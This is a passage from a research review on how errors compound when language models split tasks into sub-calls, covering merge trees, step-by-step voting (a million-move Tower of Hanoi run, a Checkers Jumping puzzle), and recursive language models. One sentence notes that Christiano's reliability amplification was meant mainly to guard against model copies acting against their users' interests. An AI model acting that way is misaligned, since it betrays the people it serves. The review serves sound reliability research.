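| 90 | 26 | 90% | 81% | 7–14% | 11% |

The prediction multiplies the success rates of all the leaves and merges, and it is close to the measured rate at every length. With only 100 problems per row, a five-point miss could be chance. The formula failed on EleutherAI's functions but suits this task well, because one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong and the parts of a list share little that would make them fail together.

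The formula works only because it uses the error rates measured at each length. Leaves stayed between 90% and 97% right, while merges got worse as the lists grew. At ten words, each tree had a single merge, and 99% of merges were right although only 85% of the final answers were, so the team must have judged merges by the inputs they received. The decline in merges therefore isn't just error inherited from earlier steps. Merges near the root handle the longest strings, so much of the new error probably arose there. A prediction based on the error rates for short lists would have greatly overestimated accuracy on long ones.

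When the prompts included examples of the letter task itself, accuracy stayed at 80% or more up to 70 words, then fell to 45% at 90. In this setting, the model split the longest lists less, using about 20 calls per problem at 50 words and about ten at 90. Splitting less reduces the number of merges but gives each leaf more to do. Using fewer calls did no visible harm at 70 words, where 84% of answers were right. At 90 words, only 87% of leaf answers were right, down from 98%, and some of the splits were also wrong.

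### Two attempts at recovery

The merge prompt told the model that it could fix any mistakes it found in the sub-answers. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues print one case where the model did so and one where it didn't, both with the same five names: Rodrigo, Carmen, Alice, Wanyue and Yutao.

In the first example, the task was to replace each name with its length and reverse the list. The model created a sub-task to count the letters but left out the names. The sub-answer was a request for the list, so the next sub-task had nothing to reverse. At the final merge, the model had the original problem in context, identified the bad split, and worked out the correct answer, 5, 6, 5, 6, 7, from the names.

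In the second case, the task was to collect the second letter of each name. A leaf call gave *n* instead of *a* for Wanyue, and the merge copied the *n* into the final answer. The merge had the full list of names and was allowed to correct mistakes, but the sub-answer looked like any other string of letters, so the error was harder to notice than a missing list.

The successful recovery was a direct answer, because the merge solved the whole problem without using the tree. This is easy with five names, but with 90 it would be about as unreliable as the single pass that the tree was meant to replace. This kind of recovery is therefore least reliable in deep trees, which need it most. The team don't report how often either outcome occurred, so the recovery rate *c* is unmeasured.

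### Depth without extra length

In all these experiments, deeper problems were also longer. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) separated depth from length for direct answers. For example, "(A and B) or (C and D)" has three operations at a depth of two, while "((A and B) or C) and D" has the same number at a depth of three. The experiment used a small model with GPT-2's architecture, trained on short true-or-false expressions and tested on longer and deeper ones.

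The correlation between depth and accuracy averaged −0.92 among expressions with the same number of operations, while the correlation between length and accuracy averaged only −0.21 among expressions of the same depth. Accuracy dropped somewhat when expressions became longer than those in training, then fluctuated without falling further, whereas greater depth reduced it to the level of guessing.

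According to He, each layer of the network can resolve about one level of nesting, so a network with few layers fails on deeply nested expressions. But networks with eight layers scored within one percentage point of those with four at every depth. If the number of layers were the limit, the larger networks should have handled deeper expressions. The training range may matter more, as it did for GPT-3 in *Faith and Fate*.

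He addresses this with a loop that removes one level of nesting per round. A "locator" model marks the innermost operations, which are ready to evaluate. A program cuts the expression after each mark, and a "replacer" model rewrites each piece, replacing the operation with its result and copying everything else. The program then joins the pieces and starts the next round. The replacer always does the same small task, however deep the original expression was.

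At depth 12, the loop was right on 66.7% of true-or-false problems, compared with 51.8% for direct answers. Guessing gives 50%, so if a failed attempt is a coin toss, the loop solved about a third of the problems and the direct method under 4%. The loop's accuracy still fell with depth, but more gently than an exponential curve. He suggests that this is because errors in different rounds are correlated. The loop may also recover from some errors, because a wrong value often doesn't change the result of a logical operation. For example, "X and false" is false even if X is wrong. A single wrong number always changes a sum, so true-or-false problems are probably a lenient test of how errors compound.

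### When splitting beats a direct answer

Accuracy fell with depth for both methods, but splitting still beat answering directly. GPT-3's step-by-step accuracy on nested arithmetic fell from 66% to 17%, while its direct accuracy fell faster, so the step-by-step figure went from four times the direct one to nearly eleven times. EleutherAI also tested whether the longer output helped only by giving the model more computation. It padded the direct prompts with blank spaces to match the length of the worked solutions, and accuracy fell slightly, so the gain must have come from what the model wrote in the steps.

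Splitting doesn't help on easy problems. Unless the model recovers from errors, the whole can't be right more often than any one of its necessary steps. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use this to derive two conditions for splitting to help. The model must be more likely to both split and merge correctly than to answer correctly without splitting, and every part must be easier than the whole. Neither condition guarantees a gain, because small error rates in many parts can add up to more than the error rate of answering directly.

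Their results show the expected crossover. On the letter task without matching examples, a single chain of reasoning did better on lists of up to ten words, and the tree did better from 20 words on. When they had the model count letters and reverse the list, the crossover came between five and seven words. To keep computation similar, they gave the single-chain method several attempts at each problem and had the model choose the most consistent answer. At 90 words, the tree still produced only about a quarter as many output tokens as the single-chain method.

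Each step also has to be small enough for the model to do. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22.5% with or without worked solutions, while guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the solutions still required the model to make large conceptual leaps in a single step.

Splitting can even reduce accuracy. When He ran the loop without separate steps for locating and replacing, so that one model had to rewrite the whole expression each round, accuracy fell to zero by depth eight, while the direct method never fell below about 50%. Random guessing on a true-or-false problem would score far above zero, so the loop had probably stopped producing valid answers, much like GPT-3 with its unmatched brackets.

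GPT-3 and Llama 3 are old models, and a current one would answer most of these problems directly. Splitting is almost certainly now worthwhile only for much longer lists and deeper expressions.

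## Voting at every step

Voting is meant to restore some of the reliability lost by splitting a task. A program runs the same call several times and keeps the answer that most of the copies give. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the copies err independently, at least two out of three are wrong only 0.03% of the time. Paul Christiano, whose iterated amplification needs errors to stay bounded over many rounds, proposed this kind of correction in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He was mainly worried about copies that act against their users' interests, but the arithmetic is the same for ordinary mistakes.

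In his version, three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each then marks the proposals it approves of, and the program picks at random among those with the most approvals. If one copy goes wrong, the other two can outvote it, provided they are better than chance at recognizing good answers.

Voting on every call can prevent more failures than voting only on the final answer, even with the same number of calls. Suppose a task takes ten calls, all of which must be right, and each is wrong 1% of the time. A single attempt fails 9.6% of the time. Running the whole task three times and taking the majority answer uses 30 calls and cuts the failure rate to 2.6%. Making each call three times and voting on each result also uses 30 calls, but cuts the failure rate to 0.3%, because an error survives only if it occurs at least twice at the same call.

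In iterated amplification, the next model learns from these answers. If each step has an error rate of *e*, the chance that at least one of ten voted calls fails is about 30*e*². The error rate therefore falls from one round to the next only if *e* starts below about 3% and training adds few errors.

### A million moves without an error

The largest test of voting at every step used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini make each move in a separate call.

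Each call received the previous move, the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it. Otherwise, the model had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call.

For every move, the program collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted and asked again. In a trial on a random sample of moves, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 0.22% of the time, which would mean about 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues calculated the *k* that each model would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and what the run would cost:

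| Model | Wrong answers per call | *k* needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

They chose GPT-4.1 mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because OpenAI's service was more dependable for millions of calls. With *k* = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

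### The voting formula

Let *p* be the probability that one call is right, and suppose all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to beat. Voting stops when either answer is *k* votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. If it contains *j* wrong votes, it contains *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*j*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*) × *p*^*j*. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *j* is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, that is

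1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A run of *s* steps succeeds if every vote does, so its probability of success is this expression to the power *s*. At *p* = 99%, a run of 1,048,575 steps has almost no chance of success with *k* = 2, a 34% chance with *k* = 3 and a 99% chance with *k* = 4. GPT-4.1 mini's measured error rate gives about a 99% chance with *k* = 3, so the perfect run was expected.

The jump from 34% to 99% also explains why long tasks need so few extra votes. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong decisions in a run is about

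*s* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 99%, raising *k* by one divides this number by 99, so the run can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required *k* therefore grows with the logarithm of *s*. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 18 quintillion moves. By this formula, a model with GPT-4.1 mini's error rate would need only *k* = 8 to have a 95% chance of finishing without an error, though each move would take at least eight calls.

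Voting looks very promising for task trees. With a 1% error rate per step, a tree of 224 calls, about the size needed for a whole book, has an 11% chance of no errors at any step. Voting with *k* = 2 would raise that to 98%, using about twice as many calls.

This result depends on small steps. A vote counts toward an answer only if the two match exactly, and a call that makes *m* moves in a row gets them all right with probability *p*^*m*. Meyerson and colleagues show that the total cost grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*^(*m*−1). At *p* = 99% and a fixed *k*, having each call make 100 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by 2.7, and 1,000 moves would multiply it by more than 20,000.

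### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that a call's chance of error is the same at every step, so a second sample is no more likely to be wrong where the first one was. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and found no move that it got wrong in both runs. This is limited evidence for the assumption, because at an error rate of 0.22%, each run contained only about 22 errors. Even if every error had a one-in-eight chance of recurring, two such runs would have no errors in common about one time in 20.

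If errors in the full run had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened much more often when the team counted long and badly formatted answers as valid. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed many of the repeated errors. The filter also rejected any position that did not contain all 20 disks exactly once.

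Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and put disk 13 on a peg where disk 2 was on top. These answers all contained the same illegal move, but the model wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as two separate answers. The right answer eventually won. A few lines of code that checked moves against the rules would have rejected both wrong answers.

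Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long run. If a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more voting makes the result worse, because the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and under 2% of the time with *k* = 10.

### A shorter puzzle that defeated voting

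Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of cells has *n* red checkers at one end, *n* blue ones at the other and an empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. As in the Hanoi run, the prompt supplied the strategy and each call made one move. The voting rule was also the same, with *k* = 3. The table gives the share of runs without an error:

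| Model | *n* | Moves | No voting | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

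With voting, a smaller model had completed a million Hanoi moves, yet here voting failed in under 200. The number of moves can't be the reason, since GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the puzzle at *n* = 16 but never at *n* = 15. Pushkin and Abbé found that both models made almost no errors on most moves. On a few moves, at *n* ≥ 12 for o4-mini and at *n* = 15 for GPT-5.2, the models were wrong more than half the time, so voting reliably picked the wrong answer.

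On the hardest moves, o4-mini mostly dropped a checker from a long row of identical ones and GPT-5.2 mostly added one, so the boards they returned were too short or too long. Pushkin and Abbé left out Meyerson and colleagues' filter and doubted that it would catch systematic errors. But a filter that counted the checkers, as the Hanoi filter counted the disks, would have caught these errors. Pushkin and Abbé's result is strong evidence against voting alone but weaker evidence against voting combined with a good check, though for most tasks nobody knows how to write such a check.

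Their own remedy, lookahead, gives the model slightly more to do in each call. If the first answers to a move disagree, the program asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and counts each sequence's answer for the disputed move as a vote. On its hardest move at *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when the sequence started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Changing the starting point corrected errors that persisted when the same question was repeated.

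Lookahead used four to five times as many tokens as plain voting for o4-mini at *n* = 12 and 13, and it wasn't always better. With Alibaba's Qwen3 at *n* = 14, plain voting succeeded in every run and lookahead in 84%. Unanimity was also a poor sign of correctness. At *n* = 17, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer 17 times out of 17 so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers per move before they could trust a unanimous vote.

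### Voters from different models

The hard moves differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggested combining models. On other tasks, though, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, so their votes may be less independent.

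*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a right answer that was among the candidates.

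### When the model has to find the parts

The Hanoi run had a million steps but no task tree and no merge steps. The puzzle has a well-known recursive solution: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others back on top. The model never used it, because the prompt supplied a rule for the next move and the program did all the splitting. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the system as executing a known plan and names planning as a next step.

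Meyerson and colleagues did try a small version of that step on multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini proposed several ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and further calls voted on which to use. The system repeated this up to a depth limit of five, and also voted on the solutions and the merged results. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, since the model could also have made mistakes in the splitting. But multiplication has textbook decompositions that the model has surely seen. The test also varied the number of votes while keeping the depth limit fixed, so it doesn't show how accuracy depends on depth.

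In this version, the voting calls chose among candidates instead of producing answers that had to match. Summaries would need something similar, because two good summaries of a chapter rarely have the same wording. In 2016, Christiano pointed out that if each copy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't recognize each other's as good, voting can't reduce the 1% chance of a bad result.

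Using a model to compare the answers introduces another source of shared error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model weighing outside answers is most easily misled by wrong answers it was already inclined to give. When the answers come from copies of the same model, their errors will be of this kind.

Lost context affects every voter in the same way. Ten copies of OpenAI's model might well all have taken the request to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal, since none of them would have had the rest of the chapter. Similarly, if a merge step receives a false sub-answer and every copy repeats it, the vote is unanimous for the false answer. Extra votes don't restore the missing context, whereas Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' merge step could recover from a bad split because it still had the original problem.

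A majority vote can make omissions more likely. Suppose that each summary of a passage has a 30% chance of mentioning a small clue. At least two out of three summaries will mention it only 22% of the time, so a program that keeps only what the majority mentions will lose the clue more often than a single call would. Keeping everything that any of the three mentions would preserve the clue 66% of the time, but it would also preserve any details that the summaries made up.

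## Models that call themselves on parts of a long prompt

In most of the trees so far, people or a fixed program decided how to split the task. A recursive language model (RLM) writes code that splits its own prompt and calls language models on the pieces. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced the method in *Recursive Language Models* (December 2025) with a single layer of calls below the root. Their 2026 revision allows up to three layers, and whether the extra layers help depends on the model and the task.

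### The prompt as a variable

Normally, the whole prompt goes into the model's context window. In an RLM, a program stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the root model only a short description of it, such as its length and opening characters. The work then proceeds in a loop:

1. The model writes code, for example to print part of the prompt, search it for a keyword or cut it into pieces.
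2. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables.
3. The program shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code printed, and the model writes more code.
4. The loop ends when the model marks a piece of text or a variable as its final answer.

The code can also call a language model from inside a loop, so a few lines can send a thousand pieces to separate calls. It stores the sub-answers in variables, so the root model doesn't have to read them all and the final answer can be longer than any context window.

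One text in OOLONG, a benchmark for counting over a whole text, lists 3,182 general-knowledge questions, each with an answer of one of six types, such as a number, a place or a person. The text doesn't give the types, and the task is to say whether one type is more common than another. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that asked a model to label the questions in batches, then counted the labels in Python. The counting, which merged the results from the batches, could hardly go wrong once the labels were in a readable form. The code counted at most 1,000 of the questions, but the final answer was still right, because a comparison of two totals can be right even when many labels are missing or wrong.

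An RLM also loses less context than a summary tree, because the full text stays in the variable and the root can go back to it. In another run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival, using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It searched for keywords, sent a promising article to a sub-call, and checked the name with two more calls before answering. The run cost about eight cents. However, a sub-call still gets only the text that the code passes to it, so a passage that is misleading out of context will still mislead it.

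### What recursion depth means

At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, its code can call models that answer directly, making a two-level tree. At depth 2, it can also open nested sessions, each with its own variable, code and calls. Depth 3 allows one more layer of sessions.

These depths are limits, so a run with a limit of three may use only one layer. When the limit is above 1, the prompt offers the model one function for a plain call and another for a nested session, and recommends the session for complex sub-tasks. Raising the limit above 1 therefore changes the prompt's length as well as the allowed depth. In the GPT-5 experiments, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled everything below the root, so a deeper tree gave some of the splitting to a weaker model.

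### Results against a single pass and compaction

Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, up to 4.2 million tokens long.
- BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require facts from several documents. The team used 150 of them, with 1,000 documents each.
- The OOLONG test has 50 questions about texts of 131,000 tokens.
- OOLONG-Pairs, the team's own variant, has 20 questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. Each question asks for every pair of users whose entries meet some condition.

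All scores are out of 100:

| Model and task | Single pass | Compaction | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
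| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

At depth 1, the RLM beat the single pass in every comparison, but not all of these comparisons are informative. The BrowseComp-Plus documents were far too long for either model's context window, so the single pass could not have succeeded. The OOLONG texts did fit, and on them the RLM scored 12 points higher than the single pass with each model, or about six more questions out of 50.

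The large gain on OOLONG-Pairs has a lot to do with how the answer is written out. In one of the printed runs, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A program can list them in a short loop, while a single model call has to write them out one by one. This would explain why GPT-5 scored 43.9 even at depth 0, where it makes no sub-calls.

The comparison with compaction is most useful on BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5, depth 1 scored 91.3 and compaction scored 70.5; with Qwen3-Coder, the scores were 44.7 and 38.0. To save money, the team had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries for GPT-5, though a check on 20 questions found that this made little difference. On the OOLONG tasks, the text fitted easily into GPT-5's window, so there was probably little to compact, and compaction's scores and costs were close to those of the single pass.

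Much of the RLM's advantage comes from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, a coding agent that used GPT-5 and read the text from a file, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 64.0 on CodeQA, slightly above the RLM at depth 1. Sub-calls matter more when a task depends on the meaning of every line. On OOLONG, they raised GPT-5's score from 36 to 56, because code without sub-calls can only classify questions by keywords.

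### Greater depth in the revised paper

GPT-5's average over the four tasks rose with depth, from 66.8 at depth 1 to 70.0 at depth 2 and 71.0 at depth 3. Most of the rise came from OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 questions, and the gain on OOLONG amounts to a single question. Still, compounding errors would have lowered the average.

From depth 1 to depth 2, Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26, a loss of about 11 questions out of 50. Over the same change, its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.0, a gain of 35 questions out of 150. The gain is better supported than the loss because it comes from three times as many questions.

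Zhang and colleagues write that greater depth made Qwen3-Coder worse on average, which they attribute to syntax errors. The model often writes code that doesn't run, and nested sessions give it more chances to do so. This may well explain the drop on OOLONG. However, the average over the four tasks fell only from 43 to about 41.5, and syntax errors can't explain a gain of 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus. I suspect nested sessions helped there because they could search a large batch of documents, whereas a plain call has to read everything it receives.

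Failures at the root also lowered the scores, even when the sub-answers were usable. In one OOLONG-Pairs run at depth 1, Qwen3-Coder stored a complete list of pairs in a variable in its first step. It then checked the list, rebuilt it five times with new calls, and finally wrote out a different, incorrect answer at the root. The inherited labels did not cause this failure, since the model never returned the list it had built from them.

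Zhang and colleagues found that RLM runs often recovered from a bad first split, although a good first split still mattered for the final score. Unlike a merge step in a summary tree, an RLM can try another split because the text is still in the variable.

How the model splits a task can matter more than how many levels it uses. The team tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose sub-problems depend on one another. The single pass solved 38.7% of the problems and the RLM at depth 1 solved 50.6%, but on the mathematics problems the single pass solved 26.0% and the RLM only 5.6%. The team then instructed the RLM to list the sub-problems, delegate each one, and check every answer before another call used it. Still at depth 1, it solved 65.6% overall and 32.0% of the mathematics problems. The instructions changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the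 checks alone. Similar instructions lowered the single pass's overall score to 28.6%.

### Wang's reproduction

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested RLMs with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tests used OOLONG and a simpler task, finding one item planted in a long unrelated text:

| Task and model | Single pass | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted item, DeepSeek | 100 | 85 | 70 |
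| Planted item, Kimi | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that one layer of calls helps on complex tasks and that a second makes models "overthink". The scores fit this, but each comes from only 20 questions and one run. DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 means it got 14 questions right instead of 17. Even if the second layer made no difference, two groups of 20 would differ by at least three right answers almost half the time. On OOLONG, which gives partial credit for numbers close to the right one, the losses are equivalent to one or two questions. No score rose at depth 2, which is mild evidence that the second layer lowers scores.

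There is stronger evidence that RLMs can do worse than a single pass on an easy task. DeepSeek found the planted item in 20 of 20 trials with a single pass and in 14 of 20 at depth 2. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50.

DeepSeek's figures for the planted item also match simple compounding. At depth 1, a session succeeded 85% of the time. If each run at depth 2 relied on one nested session that was just as reliable, both sessions would succeed 72% of the time, close to the measured 70%. For Kimi, the same calculation gives 81%, and the measured rate was 90%, a difference of only two answers.

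DeepSeek's score of 0.0 on OOLONG is a poor measure of how well it could count. According to Wang's notes, the model found the answers but gave long explanations instead of the short form that the scoring program required. At least part of the rise to 42.1 therefore comes from better formatting, although Wang presents it as a gain in reasoning. Kimi did not have this formatting problem in the single pass, and it lost 27 points when it worked as an RLM.

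Wang's texts may also have been too short for splitting to help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5, the RLM was consistently better than the single pass only above about 16,000 tokens. Their main test used 131,000 tokens, while Wang used OOLONG texts of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. The tally in one of Wang's printed answers includes only four abbreviations and three entities. One of Zhang and colleagues' texts has 787 questions in 32,000 tokens, so a list with so few of each type is probably only one or two thousand tokens long.

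### Three kinds of failure

Wang read the models' raw output and describes three ways in which the runs failed, with an example of each but no counts.

Sometimes the model's answer did not come from the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek was asked to find the "special magic numbers" in a text and instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are known as magic numbers in nuclear physics. Wang attributes this to deep recursion. The question may also have contributed, because it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", apparently a blank that a program had failed to fill in. In a single pass, the model could still find the only such number in the text, but a sub-call that received the question without the right passage would have had to rely on what the model remembered about magic numbers.

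Other runs produced an answer in an unusable form. Kimi spent over 20 minutes on one OOLONG question, then returned an unexecuted line of Python that would have printed the answer. The code contained a definite count, but the scoring program couldn't accept the code as an answer. This happened at depth 1, so nested sessions weren't the cause.

The model could also keep working long after it should have stopped. DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds on a question about which of two labels was more common, writing out every label, then a tally, then a comparison. Wang reports that, in the logs, the model made new calls to verify answers it had already extracted.

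Needless work made the runs very slow. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the planted item in a single pass, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Kimi's average reached 545.5 seconds. The largest proportional increase came from using an RLM at all, which multiplied DeepSeek's time by about 25, while the second layer multiplied it by about four, although Wang calls the growth exponential. DeepSeek's token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. Some of the delay may be avoidable, since Zhang and colleagues' implementation runs its sub-calls one after another and they expect parallel calls to be much faster.

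Most of these failures have a different cause from the errors that pass up a summary tree. A false statement in a summary looks like a true one, so the next call gets no sign that it is wrong. A missing answer or a line of unexecuted code is easy to detect, and better software can prevent some of these failures. At first, all of Kimi's RLM runs failed because the program couldn't find the answer in the model's written-out reasoning, but a small change to the program fixed this. Wang's results therefore suggest that nested sessions with these models can be unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence about how factual errors grow with depth.

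### What the theory promises

The theoretical argument for depth doesn't apply to such shallow trees. The gain that Yang and colleagues proved requires unlimited nesting. A fixed number of levels can't beat periodic summaries, however elaborate the program around the model, so their result gives no reason to expect a gain from raising the limit from one layer to two or three. For the full gain, the number of levels has to grow with the problem, exponentially in the worst case.

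(Their depth numbers differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. In the theory, depth 1 means no recursive calls at all, so an RLM with one layer of sub-calls has a theoretical depth of 2.)

The theorem also assumes that each context is at least as long as the original input, but RLMs are meant to handle inputs that don't fit. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion alone doesn't help a model find a fact in a text it can't read. The model also needs a way to bring the relevant passage into a context, which an RLM does with code that searches and splits the prompt.

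They discuss error accumulation only briefly. They accept that mistakes in sub-tasks can spread, especially with deeper nesting, but argue that a model doing the same work in one long context runs the same risk. They add that a finished sub-task returns only its answer, so a mistake in its working can't mislead the other sub-tasks. But if the mistake makes the answer wrong, the parent still receives that wrong answer.

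### Training a model to use recursion

Training can remove many of the formatting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 selected runs in which Qwen3-Coder had worked as an RLM. Qwen3-Coder had misused the marker for a final answer written as text in 16% of its turns, and the marker for a final answer stored in a variable in 13%. A program corrected common mistakes before training. The trained model scored a median of 28% higher than the same model with prompting alone and ran more than three times as fast, which the team attributes to better decisions and fewer mistakes. But the model was trained and tested at depth 1, so the result doesn't show whether training would prevent a loss at depth 2.

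Much deeper recursion worked well in a test with exact calculations. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model received the entire written-out calculation at every step, while the recursive model received only its current sub-task and the answers returned to it. Both had the same architecture and training calculations.

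On calculations no longer or deeper than those in training, both models were almost perfect. On longer ones, the difference was dramatic. The lengths below are multiples of the training limit, which was 595 tokens:

| Length of the calculation | Recursive model | Model that saw everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5–3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
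| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing the last digit would be right about 10% of the time, so the model that saw everything was effectively guessing at twice the training length. On expressions nested more than twice as deep as any in training, the recursive model's accuracy stayed high, while the other model's fell steadily.

The recursive model lost accuracy on the longest calculations faster than a constant error rate would predict. At a constant rate, its 99.6% accuracy just below the training limit would have dropped to about 98% at three to five times that limit, but it scored 92.4%. Yang and colleagues explain the fall to 76.4% by noting that some sub-tasks had become longer than any in training. This fits the earlier results from *Faith and Fate*, where models became less reliable on problems larger than those they were trained on.

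Hiding the rest of the calculation also kept the recursive model from learning misleading shortcuts. In one test, the right answer during training always matched a value returned deep inside the calculation. The model that saw the whole calculation learned to copy that value. When the team broke the match, it still copied the value 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The recursive model couldn't see the value at the point where copying it would have helped, and it was right 87.3% of the time.

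Other trained models lost more accuracy on harder problems. In the earlier Go test, the recursive copy lost more than half its accuracy on longer searches. The same paper describes a three-billion-parameter language model trained to solve logic puzzles by recursive search. It trained only on easy and medium puzzles, and got 98% of the easy ones right, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The much larger Qwen3-235B, prompted without this training, scored 51.4% on the hard puzzles.

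Training therefore seems able to prevent much of the loss from bad formatting and poor use of sub-calls. It doesn't prevent wrong answers on sub-tasks unlike those in training, and these errors can still pass up the tree. The results also aren't a direct comparison of trained and prompted models as depth increases, because Wang's models had to manage open-ended programming sessions, while the small models in the calculation test learned from exact examples of every step.

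The theory behind the calculation test also assumes that the right answer to a sub-task depends only on the sub-task's own description. This is true of square(4), which has the same value wherever it appears, but it is often false for long texts. The request to dance in *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, is ambiguous without the rest of the chapter, and training on the isolated passage would not resolve the ambiguity.

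## Which sub-answers were hardest to use

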